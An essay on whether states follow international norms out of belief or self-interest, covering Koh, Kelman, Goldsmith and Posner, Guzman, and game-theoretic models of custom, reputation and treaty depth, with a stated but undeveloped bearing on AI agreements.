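# Do states follow international norms out of belief or self-interest? The rationalist critique of norm internalization and its bearing on AI agreements

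## What does it mean to say that a norm has no effect of its own?

A norm is a shared standard of how one ought to act. A person, organisation or state internalizes a norm when it comes to accept the norm as its own, and so has a reason to follow it apart from reward, punishment or reputation. Scholars of international law and politics took up this idea in earnest in the 1990s to explain why states keep rules that no world police force enforces. Rationalist critics, who take actors' goals as given and explain their conduct by the incentives they face, reply that self-interest would produce much the same conduct, and that the norm itself may explain nothing. In the case of AI, the question is about the governments and companies that make promises about the technology, not the behaviour of AI models.

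In a 1999 lecture, *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, the American international lawyer Harold Koh used driving in England, where everyone keeps left and the law tells them to, to distinguish four ways a rule might relate to conduct. The first is coincidence, where each driver happens to keep left and the rule has nothing to do with it. This might explain one driver's conduct, but hardly that of millions. The second is conformity, where drivers know the rule and follow it when it suits them, without feeling bound by it. The third is compliance, where drivers accept the rule to gain some external benefit, such as avoiding a fine or a collision. The fourth is obedience, where drivers have made the rule part of their own values and would presumably keep left on an empty road at night.

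Koh uses "compliance" more narrowly than most writers on treaties, who apply the word to any conduct that matches a rule, whatever the reason. The word has that broad sense here, except in discussions of Koh's scheme or the psychologist Herbert Kelman's.

An observer would see all four kinds of driver behave the same way, but they would respond differently if something changed. In September 1967 Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right, and Swedish drivers complied. Few of them can have valued driving on the left for its own sake. They may have held a more general norm of driving where the law says, but fear of a head-on crash would also have been enough to make them switch.

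Kelman had drawn a similar distinction four decades before Koh, in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), and returned to it in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). People comply when they accept influence to win a reward or approval from whoever exerts it, or to escape punishment or disapproval. They identify when they accept it to keep up a relationship that forms part of how they see themselves, as a recruit might take on the opinions of the regiment. They internalize when they accept it because the behaviour fits values they already hold. In Kelman's account, compliance depends on surveillance, while identification depends on the relationship being on the person's mind. Internalized behaviour tends to appear whenever the relevant values come into play, whether or not anyone is watching, though Kelman adds that it can still lose out to competing values. A single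 breach therefore does not prove that the norm was never internalized.

Kelman tested those conditions in the 1958 experiment by playing one of four taped interviews to Black first-year college students. The interviews were about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as having control over things the students wanted, one as attractive, one as credible, and a fourth, for comparison, as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires, one when the speaker was both watching and on their minds, one when the speaker was only on their minds, and one when the speaker was neither. The powerful speaker's influence depended on surveillance, the attractive speaker's on the students having the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's on neither. Kelman's doctoral research had already shown how much conduct and belief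 can differ. Seventh-grade pupils who were given strong instructions and an assured reward for agreeing wrote the most essays in favour of a view about comic books that they had not held before, but pupils with a freer choice changed their minds more.

Nobody can run such an experiment on a foreign ministry. Kelman could turn surveillance on and off, but rival states watch each other's armies and factories as closely as they can, and every government knows it. A state also has no mind to hold a value, so when scholars say that a state has internalized a norm, they mean, or should mean, that its officials, judges, legislators or voters hold the norm, or that its laws and routines preserve it after those people are gone.

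### How a norm might get inside a state

Koh calls his own account of this "transnational legal process." Governments, courts, companies and campaigners deal with one another repeatedly over a rule and argue about what it requires, and an interpretation emerges. Over time, that interpretation becomes part of domestic statutes, court rulings and bureaucratic habit, and eventually part of people's values. Koh compares this with Indiana's laws on burglary and parking. People break those laws, but nobody concludes that Indiana has no law enforcement. The interaction of prosecutors, statutes, judges, police officers and penalties makes the norm part of ordinary citizens' values.

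One of Koh's international cases is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow space-based missile defence. Senators and former negotiators fought the new reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the old one. Koh counts that as an example of the process at work. It may be, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which removed much of the reason for wanting the weapons. In 2002, under George W. Bush, the United States used the treaty's exit clause to withdraw, so American officials had not internalized a lasting attachment to the ban.

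Koh's account is also ambiguous about whether internalizing a norm means writing it into law or accepting it as a value. Either can happen without the other. Once a treaty rule becomes a domestic statute, an official who breaks it may face a judge, a hostile committee or the end of a career. That effect is real and may be the most important one, but it works on the official as a parking fine works on a driver, whether or not the official accepts the norm as a value.

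Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a three-stage norm "life cycle" that ends in internalization. In the first stage, campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of states. In the second, a cascade, other states join quickly, often without pressure at home. Their main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Few now debate whether women should vote, whether slavery is useful, or whether armies should spare medical staff. Finnemore and Sikkink think norms reach this stage largely through professional training and habit, and they make clear that many norms never reach it.

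A rationalist could accept much of this. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the cascade to legitimacy, conformity and esteem, and a government that adopts a norm to look legitimate, and so to stay in office, is responding to an incentive. Even the wish for others' good opinion falls under Kelman's "compliance". Only the last stage requires internalization in the strict sense, and evidence for it is hard to find because people do not discuss what they take for granted. For example, the journal that published Finnemore and Sikkink's article, *International Organization*, carried only one article on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suggest that a well-internalized norm may explain this, and that editors did not have to reject such papers because nobody thought to write them. That could be right, but the journal's record would look the same if scholars had privately thought the subject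 important and held back because they expected rejection.

### Interest as the common cause

Critics express this suspicion by calling norms epiphenomenal, meaning that norms accompany an outcome without helping to cause it. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so holding up the needle would not stop the rain. In the rationalist argument, a state's interests similarly cause both its support for a norm and its compliance. A country with no whaling fleet and no taste for whale meat, for example, loses nothing by declaring whaling wrong. Its conduct matches its declaration, but it would not have hunted whales without the declaration either.

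The claim has a simple causal form. Let I stand for a state's interests, N for its acceptance of a norm and C for its conduct. On the epiphenomenal view I causes N, and I causes C, and no path runs from N to C. Across many states N and C will go together, perhaps very closely. Among states with the same interests, however, the link should disappear:

P(C | I, N) = P(C | I)

If a norm has no effect of its own, an observer who already knows a state's interests cannot better predict what the state will do by learning whether it accepts the norm. And if something changed whether the state accepts the norm without changing its interests, its behavior would stay the same.

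Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, a state accepts a norm out of interest, and accepting it then changes what the state does (I → N → C). The conduct still originates in the state's interests, but it would be different without the norm. So the plentiful evidence that powerful states write rules to suit themselves does not show that those rules have no effect once written.

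In the other arrangement, which constructivists care most about, norms and identities partly explain conduct by shaping what actors want (N → I → C). Finnemore and Sikkink point out that suffragists had to persuade most women that the vote was in their interest, and that the Red Cross had to persuade commanders that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. If norms work this way, a study that compares only states with the same interests will find no effect of the norm, because it holds fixed what the norm changed. The equation above would hold even though the norm had mattered. A fair test of the epiphenomenal claim needs to measure interests as they were before the norm arrived, without inferring them from conduct alone.

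### Three claims of different strength

Rationalist critics of norms make at least three separate claims, and people on both sides of the debate shift between them. The strongest is that norms and institutions do nothing. A more moderate claim is that they do affect conduct, but only by changing incentives. The most cautious is that internalization may well exist, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The first two cannot both be true. The third is about the evidence, so even someone who fully expects norms to matter could hold it.

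Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, comes close to the bold claim. Mearsheimer is a realist, which means he explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power. He argues that because states have no authority above them and can never be certain of one another's intentions, they must look first to survival and to their power relative to others, and the strongest write the rules accordingly. Institutions, by which he means sets of rules about how states should cooperate and compete, reflect the balance of power and have "no independent effect on state behavior". In his view, NATO was an American tool for managing power against the Soviet threat, and the balance of power, more than the alliance as such, kept Europe stable. Mearsheimer (2018), in *Rise and Fall of the Liberal International Order*, still described international rules as ones that great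 powers write to suit themselves and that states follow because they believe it is in their interest.

Yet the 1994 article is not entirely consistent. Mearsheimer also grants that institutions matter "on the margins", that NATO played a part in preventing a third world war, and that institutions are an intervening variable between power and peace. An intervening variable is part of the causal chain rather than just a reflection of power. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) had used the same phrase for a milder position. Krasner distinguished the view that international regimes (bodies of principles, norms, rules and procedures) are at best ineffectual from the view that they matter under certain limited conditions, and Mearsheimer moves between these two views.

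Evidence against the bold claim would be a case in which the rules differ, power and interests do not, and conduct follows the rules. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, their reply to Mearsheimer, concede that this ideal case hardly ever occurs, because states design institutions in response to the same conditions that drive their conduct. They propose looking for moments when power shifts quickly but institutions do not change, or when similar shocks hit regions with different institutions. The end of the Cold War was a moment of the first kind. In 1990 Mearsheimer had written that without the Soviet threat the United States was likely to abandon the Continent and NATO might disintegrate. NATO instead survived, and grew from sixteen members in 1990 to thirty-two by 2024. This counts against the forecast, but it shows only that governments found the alliance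 worth keeping, and a realist can say that it was still a useful tool for Washington.

Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which Keohane and Martin cite, is better evidence because it concerns conduct. Mitchell found that states' compliance depended on how the treaty rules were written, with other plausible causes absent or controlled for. New rules on the kinds of tanks a ship could use sharply cut the deliberate discharge of oil. If rules had no effect, their wording should not matter, so the unqualified claim that they have none looks very hard to defend.

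The oil case does not count against the moderate claim, however. Inspectors can see what sort of tank a ship has, so a shipowner who cares nothing for the sea will still fit the tank that lets the ship trade. Keohane and Martin are self-described rationalists. In their theory, institutions supply information, make promises more credible, make deals easier to reach and give states a point on which to coordinate. Self-interested states behave differently as a result, without having to believe in a norm. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner later tried to explain international law as a whole by self-interest. Evidence like Kelman's, of conduct that continues after the monitoring or the reward has ended, would count against a claim of this kind. A high rate of compliance would not be enough, nor would proof that a treaty changed behaviour. Defenders of internalization sometimes show that rules have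 an effect and then write as though they had shown that states believe in them.

Critics make the opposite mistake. They show, often convincingly, that self-interest explains a case of rule-keeping as well as belief does, and then conclude that belief played no part. This supports only the cautious claim that internalization remains unproved in that case, because conduct that both explanations predict cannot decide between them. Another example of a state keeping its word does not answer the cautious claim. Answering it requires evidence that could have looked different if officials had acted from interest alone, such as records of what they said in private or the choices they made when following the rule went against their state's interests.

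The weight the cautious claim deserves depends on who bears the burden of proof. Keohane and Martin complain that Mearsheimer accepts realism whenever the evidence is indecisive. Finnemore and Sikkink make the related point that scholars have only indirect evidence of norms, but the same is true of interests and threats. A historian who writes that a government kept a treaty out of self-interest is inferring the motive, and so is one who writes that it acted out of conviction. Self-interest may still be the better first guess, since it is common and needs few assumptions, but that does not show that any particular government acted from it.

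## How much rule-following can self-interest explain?

Customary international law consists of rules that grow out of what states generally do from a sense of legal obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. It looks least like a bargain of any part of international law because no government signs its rules. Since the sense of obligation is also part of its legal definition, it is a natural place to look for internalized norms. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the American law professors Goldsmith and Posner argued that self-interest explains the same conduct. They extended the argument to treaties in *The Limits of International Law* (2005).

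One of Goldsmith and Posner's examples is the rule that navies at war leave enemy fishing boats alone. American ships seized two Spanish boats off Cuba in 1898, and two years later the US Supreme Court ruled against the seizures because custom protected coastal fishermen. Goldsmith and Posner describe four situations in which two hostile navies would spare each other's fishing boats year after year without feeling bound by a rule, though a lawyer might infer from the pattern that they did.

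### The four games

The simplest explanation is coincidence of interest. Each state leaves the other's fishing boats alone because attacking them would make it worse off, so neither needs a promise, a threat or a rule. The boats carry little worth taking, and a warship has more useful things to do than chase them. Goldsmith and Posner give each state a payoff of 3 if both hold back and −2 if both attack. A state that attacks while its rival holds back gets −1, so it does better by holding back too. It will also hold back against an aggressive rival, as long as losing some boats without replying gives it a payoff above −2.

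The second situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, here by taking the other's boats, even though both would prefer that neither cheated.

| What the two navies do | Coincidence of interest | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One attacks and the other holds back | −1 for the attacker | 4 for the attacker, 1 for the other |
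| Both attack | −2 each | 2 each |

In the dilemma, a navy gets 4 instead of 3 by attacking a restrained rival, and 2 instead of 1 by attacking an aggressive one. Attacking adds 1 in either case, so in a single encounter both navies attack and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the two navies meet again and again with no known last encounter, and each will spare the boats until the other attacks, then attack for ever after. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A state that always holds back receives 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A state that attacks receives 4 now and 2 in every later period. Holding back is at least as good when

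3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. The attacker gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later period, so a state that values the next period at least half as much as this one does not come out ahead by attacking. The threat is believable because once one side attacks, the other's best reply is to attack too. Goldsmith and Posner call the result cooperation. Each state gives up a short-term gain to keep the other's restraint, and neither has to believe that robbing fishermen is wrong.

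Whether the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint depends on the payoffs, how quickly an attack is discovered, and how long retaliation lasts. If the war changes so that attacking an undefended fleet is worth 6 instead of 4, the minimum discount factor needed for restraint rises from one half to three quarters. At the original payoffs, the minimum is about 0.71 if a navy can attack for two periods before its rival finds out. Retaliation that lasts only one period never deters an attack at those payoffs, because the loss of 1 comes later than the gain of 1, but two periods of retaliation deter a state whose discount factor is above about 0.62. Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent mutual attack is also an equilibrium, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own conduct.

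In the third situation, coercion, one state is much stronger than the other. The weak state would like to take the strong state's boats but leaves them alone because the strong state would punish it. With the dilemma's payoffs, any punishment that lowers the weak state's payoff by more than 1 is enough. The strong state need not leave the weak state's boats alone in return unless it has its own reasons to.

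The last is coordination, where each state cares much more about following the same rule as the other than about which rule it is. Two navies might be content to keep to their own sides of a line at sea, wherever it runs, but both would suffer if they used different lines. Once they have settled on a line, neither gains by ignoring it.

Goldsmith and Posner concluded that states act according to their payoffs, and that "customary international law" is a label for the resulting patterns of behavior. They denied that custom is "an exogenous influence on states' behavior". In their view, a rule's legal status gives a state no reason to follow it beyond those it already had. This is close to Mearsheimer's bold claim, but it covers only custom. They thought treaties could help pairs of states cooperate by clarifying what counts as cheating.

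### Reading motives from events

The two authors tested this account on the history of several rules that lawyers regard as settled custom. The record on fishing boats is less consistent than the Supreme Court's ruling might suggest. Britain ordered its ships to seize French and Dutch fishing boats in 1798. A new ministry revoked the orders against the French in 1801, but insisted that the fishermen's freedom was a concession that would always depend on the convenience of the moment. A government would take this position if it were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or if the boats were hardly worth seizing.

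Goldsmith and Posner examined the neutrality principle of "free ships, free goods", under which a neutral ship protects enemy cargo on board unless the cargo is contraband. In their account, governments at war respected the principle when they had little to gain from the cargo or when a strong neutral could punish them for taking it, and disregarded it when more was at stake. They explained diplomatic immunity mostly as a set of bilateral dilemmas, in which each government protects the other's ambassadors because the other could retaliate against its own. On maritime jurisdiction, they questioned whether states had ever shared the rule that coastal waters extend three miles from shore. Scandinavian governments claimed four miles and Spain claimed six, and where weaker states did accept three miles, British naval power was often part of the reason.

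The legal historian David Golove examined Goldsmith and Posner's treatment of the American Civil War in detail. In *Leaving Customary International Law Where It Is* (2006), he called it "cherry-picked" and argued that custom had played a surprisingly robust part in the disputes between the United States and Britain over neutral rights. His objection to their method matters most for internalization. He argued that they made little use of the abundant records of what the decision-makers thought and instead inferred motives from events, so they unsurprisingly found the self-interest they had started with. *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman's (2006) review of their book, quotes these objections and adds that if Golove is right about the Civil War, the case refutes the claim it was meant to support.

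The objection to the method is sound, but direct evidence of motive does not necessarily support the case for custom. In November 1861 a Union warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their return and sent troops to Canada. Washington gave the men up, and William Seward, the Secretary of State, justified the release by America's long-held position on neutral rights. Read alone, Seward's dispatch suggests that the government was following a principle it had internalized. Yet the Attorney General, Edward Bates, wrote in his diary that he had set aside the question of legal right in cabinet and argued that war with England would end all hope of suppressing the rebellion. At least one of the decision-makers was thinking about British power, though others may have thought differently.

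Guzman also points out that a few cases can prove little. A case study can show that one rule failed to influence one state on one occasion, but Goldsmith and Posner's claim about custom is universal. No number of supporting cases would prove it, and one good counterexample would refute it.

### Can many states hold each other to a rule?

Goldsmith and Posner doubted that large groups of states could solve the prisoner's dilemma. They accepted that game theory allows it, but called the necessary assumptions "quite strong and usually unrealistic". In a treaty with many members, they argued, every state would have to be ready to punish every violator, and also every state that failed to punish, and so on. In practice the victim of a breach usually has to retaliate alone. They therefore saw an apparently universal rule as mostly a collection of bilateral deals, with some coordination and some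 coincidence of interest.

Norman and Trachtman, an economist and an international lawyer, built a formal model of the many-state dilemma in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005) and found the assumptions less demanding. Whether cooperation holds in their model depends on eight things:

- how much cooperation is worth compared with cheating;
- how many states are involved;
- whether extra members make cooperation more valuable or cheating more harmful;
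- how well states can see who is complying;
- how patient they are;
- how long they expect to deal with one another;
- how often they do so;
- what other relationships they have.

The third of these can turn Goldsmith and Posner's intuition around. In the fishing-boat dilemma, holding back costs a navy 1 and is worth 2 to its rival. Suppose that n navies share the sea, that each one's restraint is worth 2 to every other, and that all of them abandon restraint for good after any breach. A state that cheats saves 1 now and gives up 2(n − 1) − 1 in every later period, so it will comply if

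δ ≥ 1/[2(n − 1)]

With two states, the threshold is one half, as before. It is one quarter with three states and one eighteenth with ten. A larger group can hold a more impatient member to the rule because that member has more to lose. But if the benefit of 2 is divided among the other members, the threshold stays at one half regardless of group size.

The threat of permanent retaliation is hard to believe, because ten navies would be giving up a rule worth 17 to each of them in every period to punish a breach that cost each of the nine victims 2. They would have good reason to forgive the offender and carry on. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, describe the same problem with oil producers who agree to abandon their production limits permanently if one of them cheats. After a while, the cheat's president can truthfully tell the others that continued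 punishment hurts everyone and achieves nothing. Downs and Jones find few if any cases in which states have responded to a breach by scrapping a treaty and refusing ever to make a similar one; real penalties are mild. The assumption of permanent retaliation is therefore better used to estimate the most cooperation that self-interest could support than to describe what governments do.

Milder penalties can still work when members can withhold the benefit from the offender alone. Guzman's example is the trade system. Goldsmith and Posner themselves describe trade as a dilemma among many states and argue that its rules have failed to solve it. Guzman replies that governments bargain over tariffs as a group. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, they started from a 50 percent cut for everyone and negotiated exceptions. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a tariff cut offered to one member goes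 to all of them. Members must also treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones, even those from a country that buys nothing from them and so has nothing to withhold in return. If trade deals were really bilateral, an importer could ignore such a country. Goldsmith and Posner point to the exception for free-trade areas, but Guzman answers that in 2006 the United States had no such agreement with Europe, China, Japan or Brazil, and owed all of them equal treatment.

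Guzman's argument is stronger on how the rules are written and negotiated, but his own example partly supports Goldsmith and Posner on enforcement. When a member raises tariffs to protect an industry without compensating the countries it harms, each of those countries may withdraw concessions of equivalent value. Individual countries therefore impose the penalty for breaking a multilateral rule, much as Goldsmith and Posner would expect.

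Norman and Trachtman make a more basic objection, that the claim that custom has no influence is either tautological or wrong. If self-interest and law are defined as rival motives, a model in which states act only from self-interest will find no role for law. If law can change the payoffs, it can influence conduct through self-interest. A shared rule might do this by settling what counts as cooperation, so that states can recognise a breach, or by tying one rule to the rest of the legal system, so that a breach puts more at risk. States make custom together, but each finds it already in place, just as no single driver chooses which side of the road to use. *Translation of Common Sense* similarly describes custom as constraining states in the short term while reflecting their long-term interest.

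This reply succeeds against Goldsmith and Posner's bold claim that custom does not affect conduct at all. Norman and Trachtman show only that it could under certain conditions, but Goldsmith and Posner had not shown that those conditions are never met. In Norman and Trachtman's model, however, *opinio juris* is a government's intention to propose or accept a rule as law, with the consequences that follow. A government could take that legal position without any conviction.

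### What a good name is worth

Guzman's main argument is that reputation can discipline a state even when the victim of a breach is too weak to retaliate. A state that keeps its obligations looks reliable, so other states make agreements with it more readily and have more reason to honour their own promises to it. It loses some of these benefits if it breaks an obligation. Other states treat lawbreaking as evidence of how a government will behave later, so even a purely selfish government has a reason to follow a rule because it is law.

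The effect may be small. In a single round of the fishing-boat dilemma, a state gains 1 more by attacking than by holding back. It still attacks if it would lose 0.5 in future dealings, but not if it would lose 1.2. Guzman argues that incentives act at the margin. A reputational loss of 0.5 changes every decision in which the temptation is between 0 and 0.5, but none in which it is 3. Custom would have no influence at all only if no state had ever faced a choice that close. Guzman calls this a rather surprising thing to believe, and it is hard to disagree. He also acknowledges that he knows of no strong evidence about how much influence custom has.

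Guzman finds an example in Goldsmith and Posner's own treatment of treaties. They say that states regard a treaty as a more serious commitment than an informal agreement. Guzman replies that if governments only wanted to signal how serious they were, they could print important agreements on red paper and lesser ones on green. He thinks they use treaties because customary law requires states to keep them, so a government that breaks one shows that it will disregard a legal obligation as well as a promise. The argument is ingenious but not conclusive. A convention of taking treaties seriously could sustain itself, as a convention of using red paper would if everyone had followed it for three centuries, and Goldsmith and Posner can describe that as coordination.

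Goldsmith and Posner gave reasons to expect concern for reputation to have little effect, though they did not deny that leaders care about it. One reason was that a state has several reputations, an argument Downs and Jones had developed in 2002. Downs and Jones compare the state to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build your website. If you hardly know him, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and not let him look after your house while you are abroad. But if he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude that he is bad at programming and still let him look after the house.

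Downs and Jones argue that governments reason in the same way. The burden of keeping an agreement varies with recessions, elections and wars, and a state tends to break agreements whose benefits barely exceed that burden. A breach therefore leads others to doubt only the agreements that are exposed to similar shocks and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. Suppose a state has twenty agreements and would lose 0.5 on each one whose partners came to doubt it. If it had a single reputation, a breach would raise doubts about all twenty, and it would lose 10. If only three of the agreements face similar shocks and matter no more to the state than the broken one, it would lose 1.5, and many more breaches would become worthwhile.

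Downs and Jones draw their examples mostly from American foreign policy. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation planned around the US record with their own organisation. The NATO allies fought together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia during a trade dispute with each other over bananas. When a few Haitian security personnel turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, a US official lamented the damage to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone felt a need to call Germany to reassure it, since no German official would have thought that Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. They also distinguish reputation from punishment by linkage. A government that threatens China's trade status over human rights is trying to change China's conduct, and need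 not believe that a country that jails dissidents will also cheat on tariffs.

If Downs and Jones are right, reputation is weakest where people most often appeal to it. They expect it to support trade and security agreements more than environmental and human rights ones, because shocks to trade and security spill over into more areas. It also protects strong states better than weak ones, at least where a state can choose whom to cheat. A major partner learns little from seeing a state break a promise to a minor one, while a small state that sees another small state cheated has good reason to worry. New governments have the most to gain from a clean record, because others have not yet learned in which areas they are reliable.

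Guzman answers that a state that values its reputation will keep trade rules it would otherwise break, even if that reputation covers only trade. Downs and Jones would not object, since they write that "reputation matters, just not so much as some might like." The two sides disagree about how much it matters, and neither measured this. Downs and Jones support their account with illustrations and with the observation that states comply at different rates in different areas, but the rates would also differ if compliance were more burdensome in some areas than in others. They acknowledge that little is known about how closely the shocks to different agreements are related.

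Reputation makes belief harder to detect. Fear of retaliation leaves many cases of rule-keeping unexplained, especially those in which the victim is weak or the rule protects nobody in particular. Guzman attributes some of these cases to concern for reputation, another form of self-interest, though conviction might seem the obvious explanation. He defends international law against Goldsmith and Posner, but on his account governments follow it through what Kelman would call compliance. They should therefore be less likely to follow it when a breach would stay secret or when the only states watching do not matter to them.

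### The authors' defence, sixteen years later

Posner and Goldsmith (2021) say in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* that their book has aged well. They object that critics misread them as calling international law a fiction. They had meant to see how much of states' conduct they could explain with deliberately simple assumptions, including that states have no wish to comply for its own sake, and they still know of no theory that explains as much from such simple premises. They now write that the terms of a treaty or a customary rule matter quite a lot to whether states manage to cooperate. This position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier denial that custom influences states, and it concedes much of what Norman and Trachtman had asked for.

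In the essay, Posner and Goldsmith also point to events. They say that international lawyers in the 1990s expected the law to keep growing and had no good explanation for its retreat. The United States under Donald Trump disabled the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, and Joe Biden's administration accepted much of the underlying complaint. Russia invaded Georgia and annexed Crimea. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, had recorded fifteen straight years of democratic decline. Posner and Goldsmith admit that they predicted none of this, but they had warned in their book that rules would give way when they stopped serving powerful states, and that agreements which depend on many states acting together were the most fragile. Meanwhile, much ordinary international law, most of it bilateral, kept working.

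Rationalists also point to the growing use of agreements that are not legally binding, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and parts of the Paris climate agreement. If states complied out of a sense of legal obligation, it would be odd for governments to leave that obligation out so often when they want something done. This is a fair objection to lawyers who think that legal form itself makes states more likely to comply, but not to internalization in general, since officials can believe in a norm that no treaty makes binding.

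The retreat is real evidence against the view that free trade or the ban on conquest had become second nature to the great powers, but it is weaker evidence for Goldsmith and Posner's own theory. They define a state's interest as whatever its leaders prefer, so the theory fits equally well whether new leaders reject an old rule or keep it. The political scientist Henry Farrell made a related complaint in *International Law Again, Part II* (2009), part of an exchange with Posner. He does not object to rational choice as such, but finds this version of it too vague and general to explain very much. The remedy would be to specify in advance what a government's interests are and which rules it will therefore break. Posner and Goldsmith report that researchers have since produced a large body of statistical work on compliance, but that it deals with particular treaties and has not tested general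 theories of international law.

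## Does a high rate of treaty compliance show that treaties work?

The statistical work on particular treaties grew out of a finding from the early 1990s, when the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes and several political scientists reported that states keep most of their agreements, although other states rarely punish a breach. The Chayeses thought deliberate cheating was unusual and attributed most failures to comply to vague treaty language, a shortage of money or staff, or economic and social changes outside the government's control. They therefore recommended mild remedies, such as better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing.

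High compliance with little punishment is consistent with two explanations. States may have internalized a duty to keep their promises, or they may fear retaliation, which is the rationalist explanation based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, pointed out that a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so states that comply out of fear would also rarely be punished.

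Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. In their example, a school board member suspects that music teachers exaggerate the harm done by budget cuts. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. Governments also choose which treaties to make. They seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break, so most existing treaties may be easy to comply with.

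For treaties, the equivalent of musical difficulty is depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 states join a treaty that caps a pollutant at a level 95 of them would have stayed under anyway, and 97 comply. Another 100 states join a stricter treaty whose cap only 10 would have met on their own, and 60 comply. The lenient treaty has a much higher compliance rate, but it changed the behavior of only two states, compared with 50 for the strict one.

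Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend before then, though they admit both estimates are crude. By either estimate, some famous agreements required little change. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol's first version, which governments later strengthened, codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make.

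Other arms treaties fit the argument less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements with little enforcement exist, but they suspect that these two were shallower than they looked, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This is more persuasive for START, which the two governments signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the 1987 treaty. It is also a risky way to argue, because if researchers can revise their estimate of what a state would have done without a treaty whenever the treaty turns out to be deep, no treaty can count against the theory.

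### How much cooperation can punishment support?

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to explain why deeper treaties should need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, each state charges a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount, x. In any single period, each state would gain by raising its own tariff while the other kept to the treaty. If either cheats, both return to 100 percent tariffs for a fixed number of periods, T, and then resume cooperation.

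The payoffs in their model imply that the treaty is worth Ax − Mx² to each state in every period, and that a cheat gains an extra Kx² in the period when it cheats. A, M and K are positive constants that depend on the two economies. With δ again as the discount factor, a state has no reason to cheat if

Kx² ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(Ax − Mx²)

The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the treaty benefits that the cheat loses during the punishment, valued at the time it cheats. If the two states agree on a cut half as large, the gain from cheating falls to a quarter, while the treaty's benefits fall by half at most. The punishment can therefore be short for a modest treaty but must get longer as the treaty gets deeper.

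Downs and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95. In their example, a 5 percent tariff cut needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. With one period of punishment, a state that cheats loses only 0.95 times what the treaty is worth to it in one period, which is too little. With two, it loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times that value, which is enough. Permanent punishment raises the loss to 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19 times the one-period value, but even that can sustain a cut of no more than 37.19 percent. With any deeper cut, a state would gain by cheating once, even if it lost the treaty forever.

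These figures depend on the payoffs the three authors chose, so they are not estimates of actual tariffs. The link between depth and punishment is more general, but it holds only where states are tempted to cheat. Rules on bank transfers between countries or on emergencies at sea mostly help states coordinate and need no enforcement.

The model also suggests what evidence for internalization might look like. A government that accepted a rule as its own would need less punishment than the model predicts, and perhaps none. If states kept a deep treaty for years without enforcement, even though each could have gained by cheating, rationalists would need to explain why.

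Downs and colleagues find few cases of this kind and several counterexamples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious and had no real enforcement. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, and its cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. Governments that wanted freer trade in the 1990s also strengthened enforcement. Under the old rules, an offender could veto a ruling against itself, and members had only ever authorised retaliation once. Under the World Trade Organization, authorisation became automatic unless the offender withdrew the measure or provided compensation.

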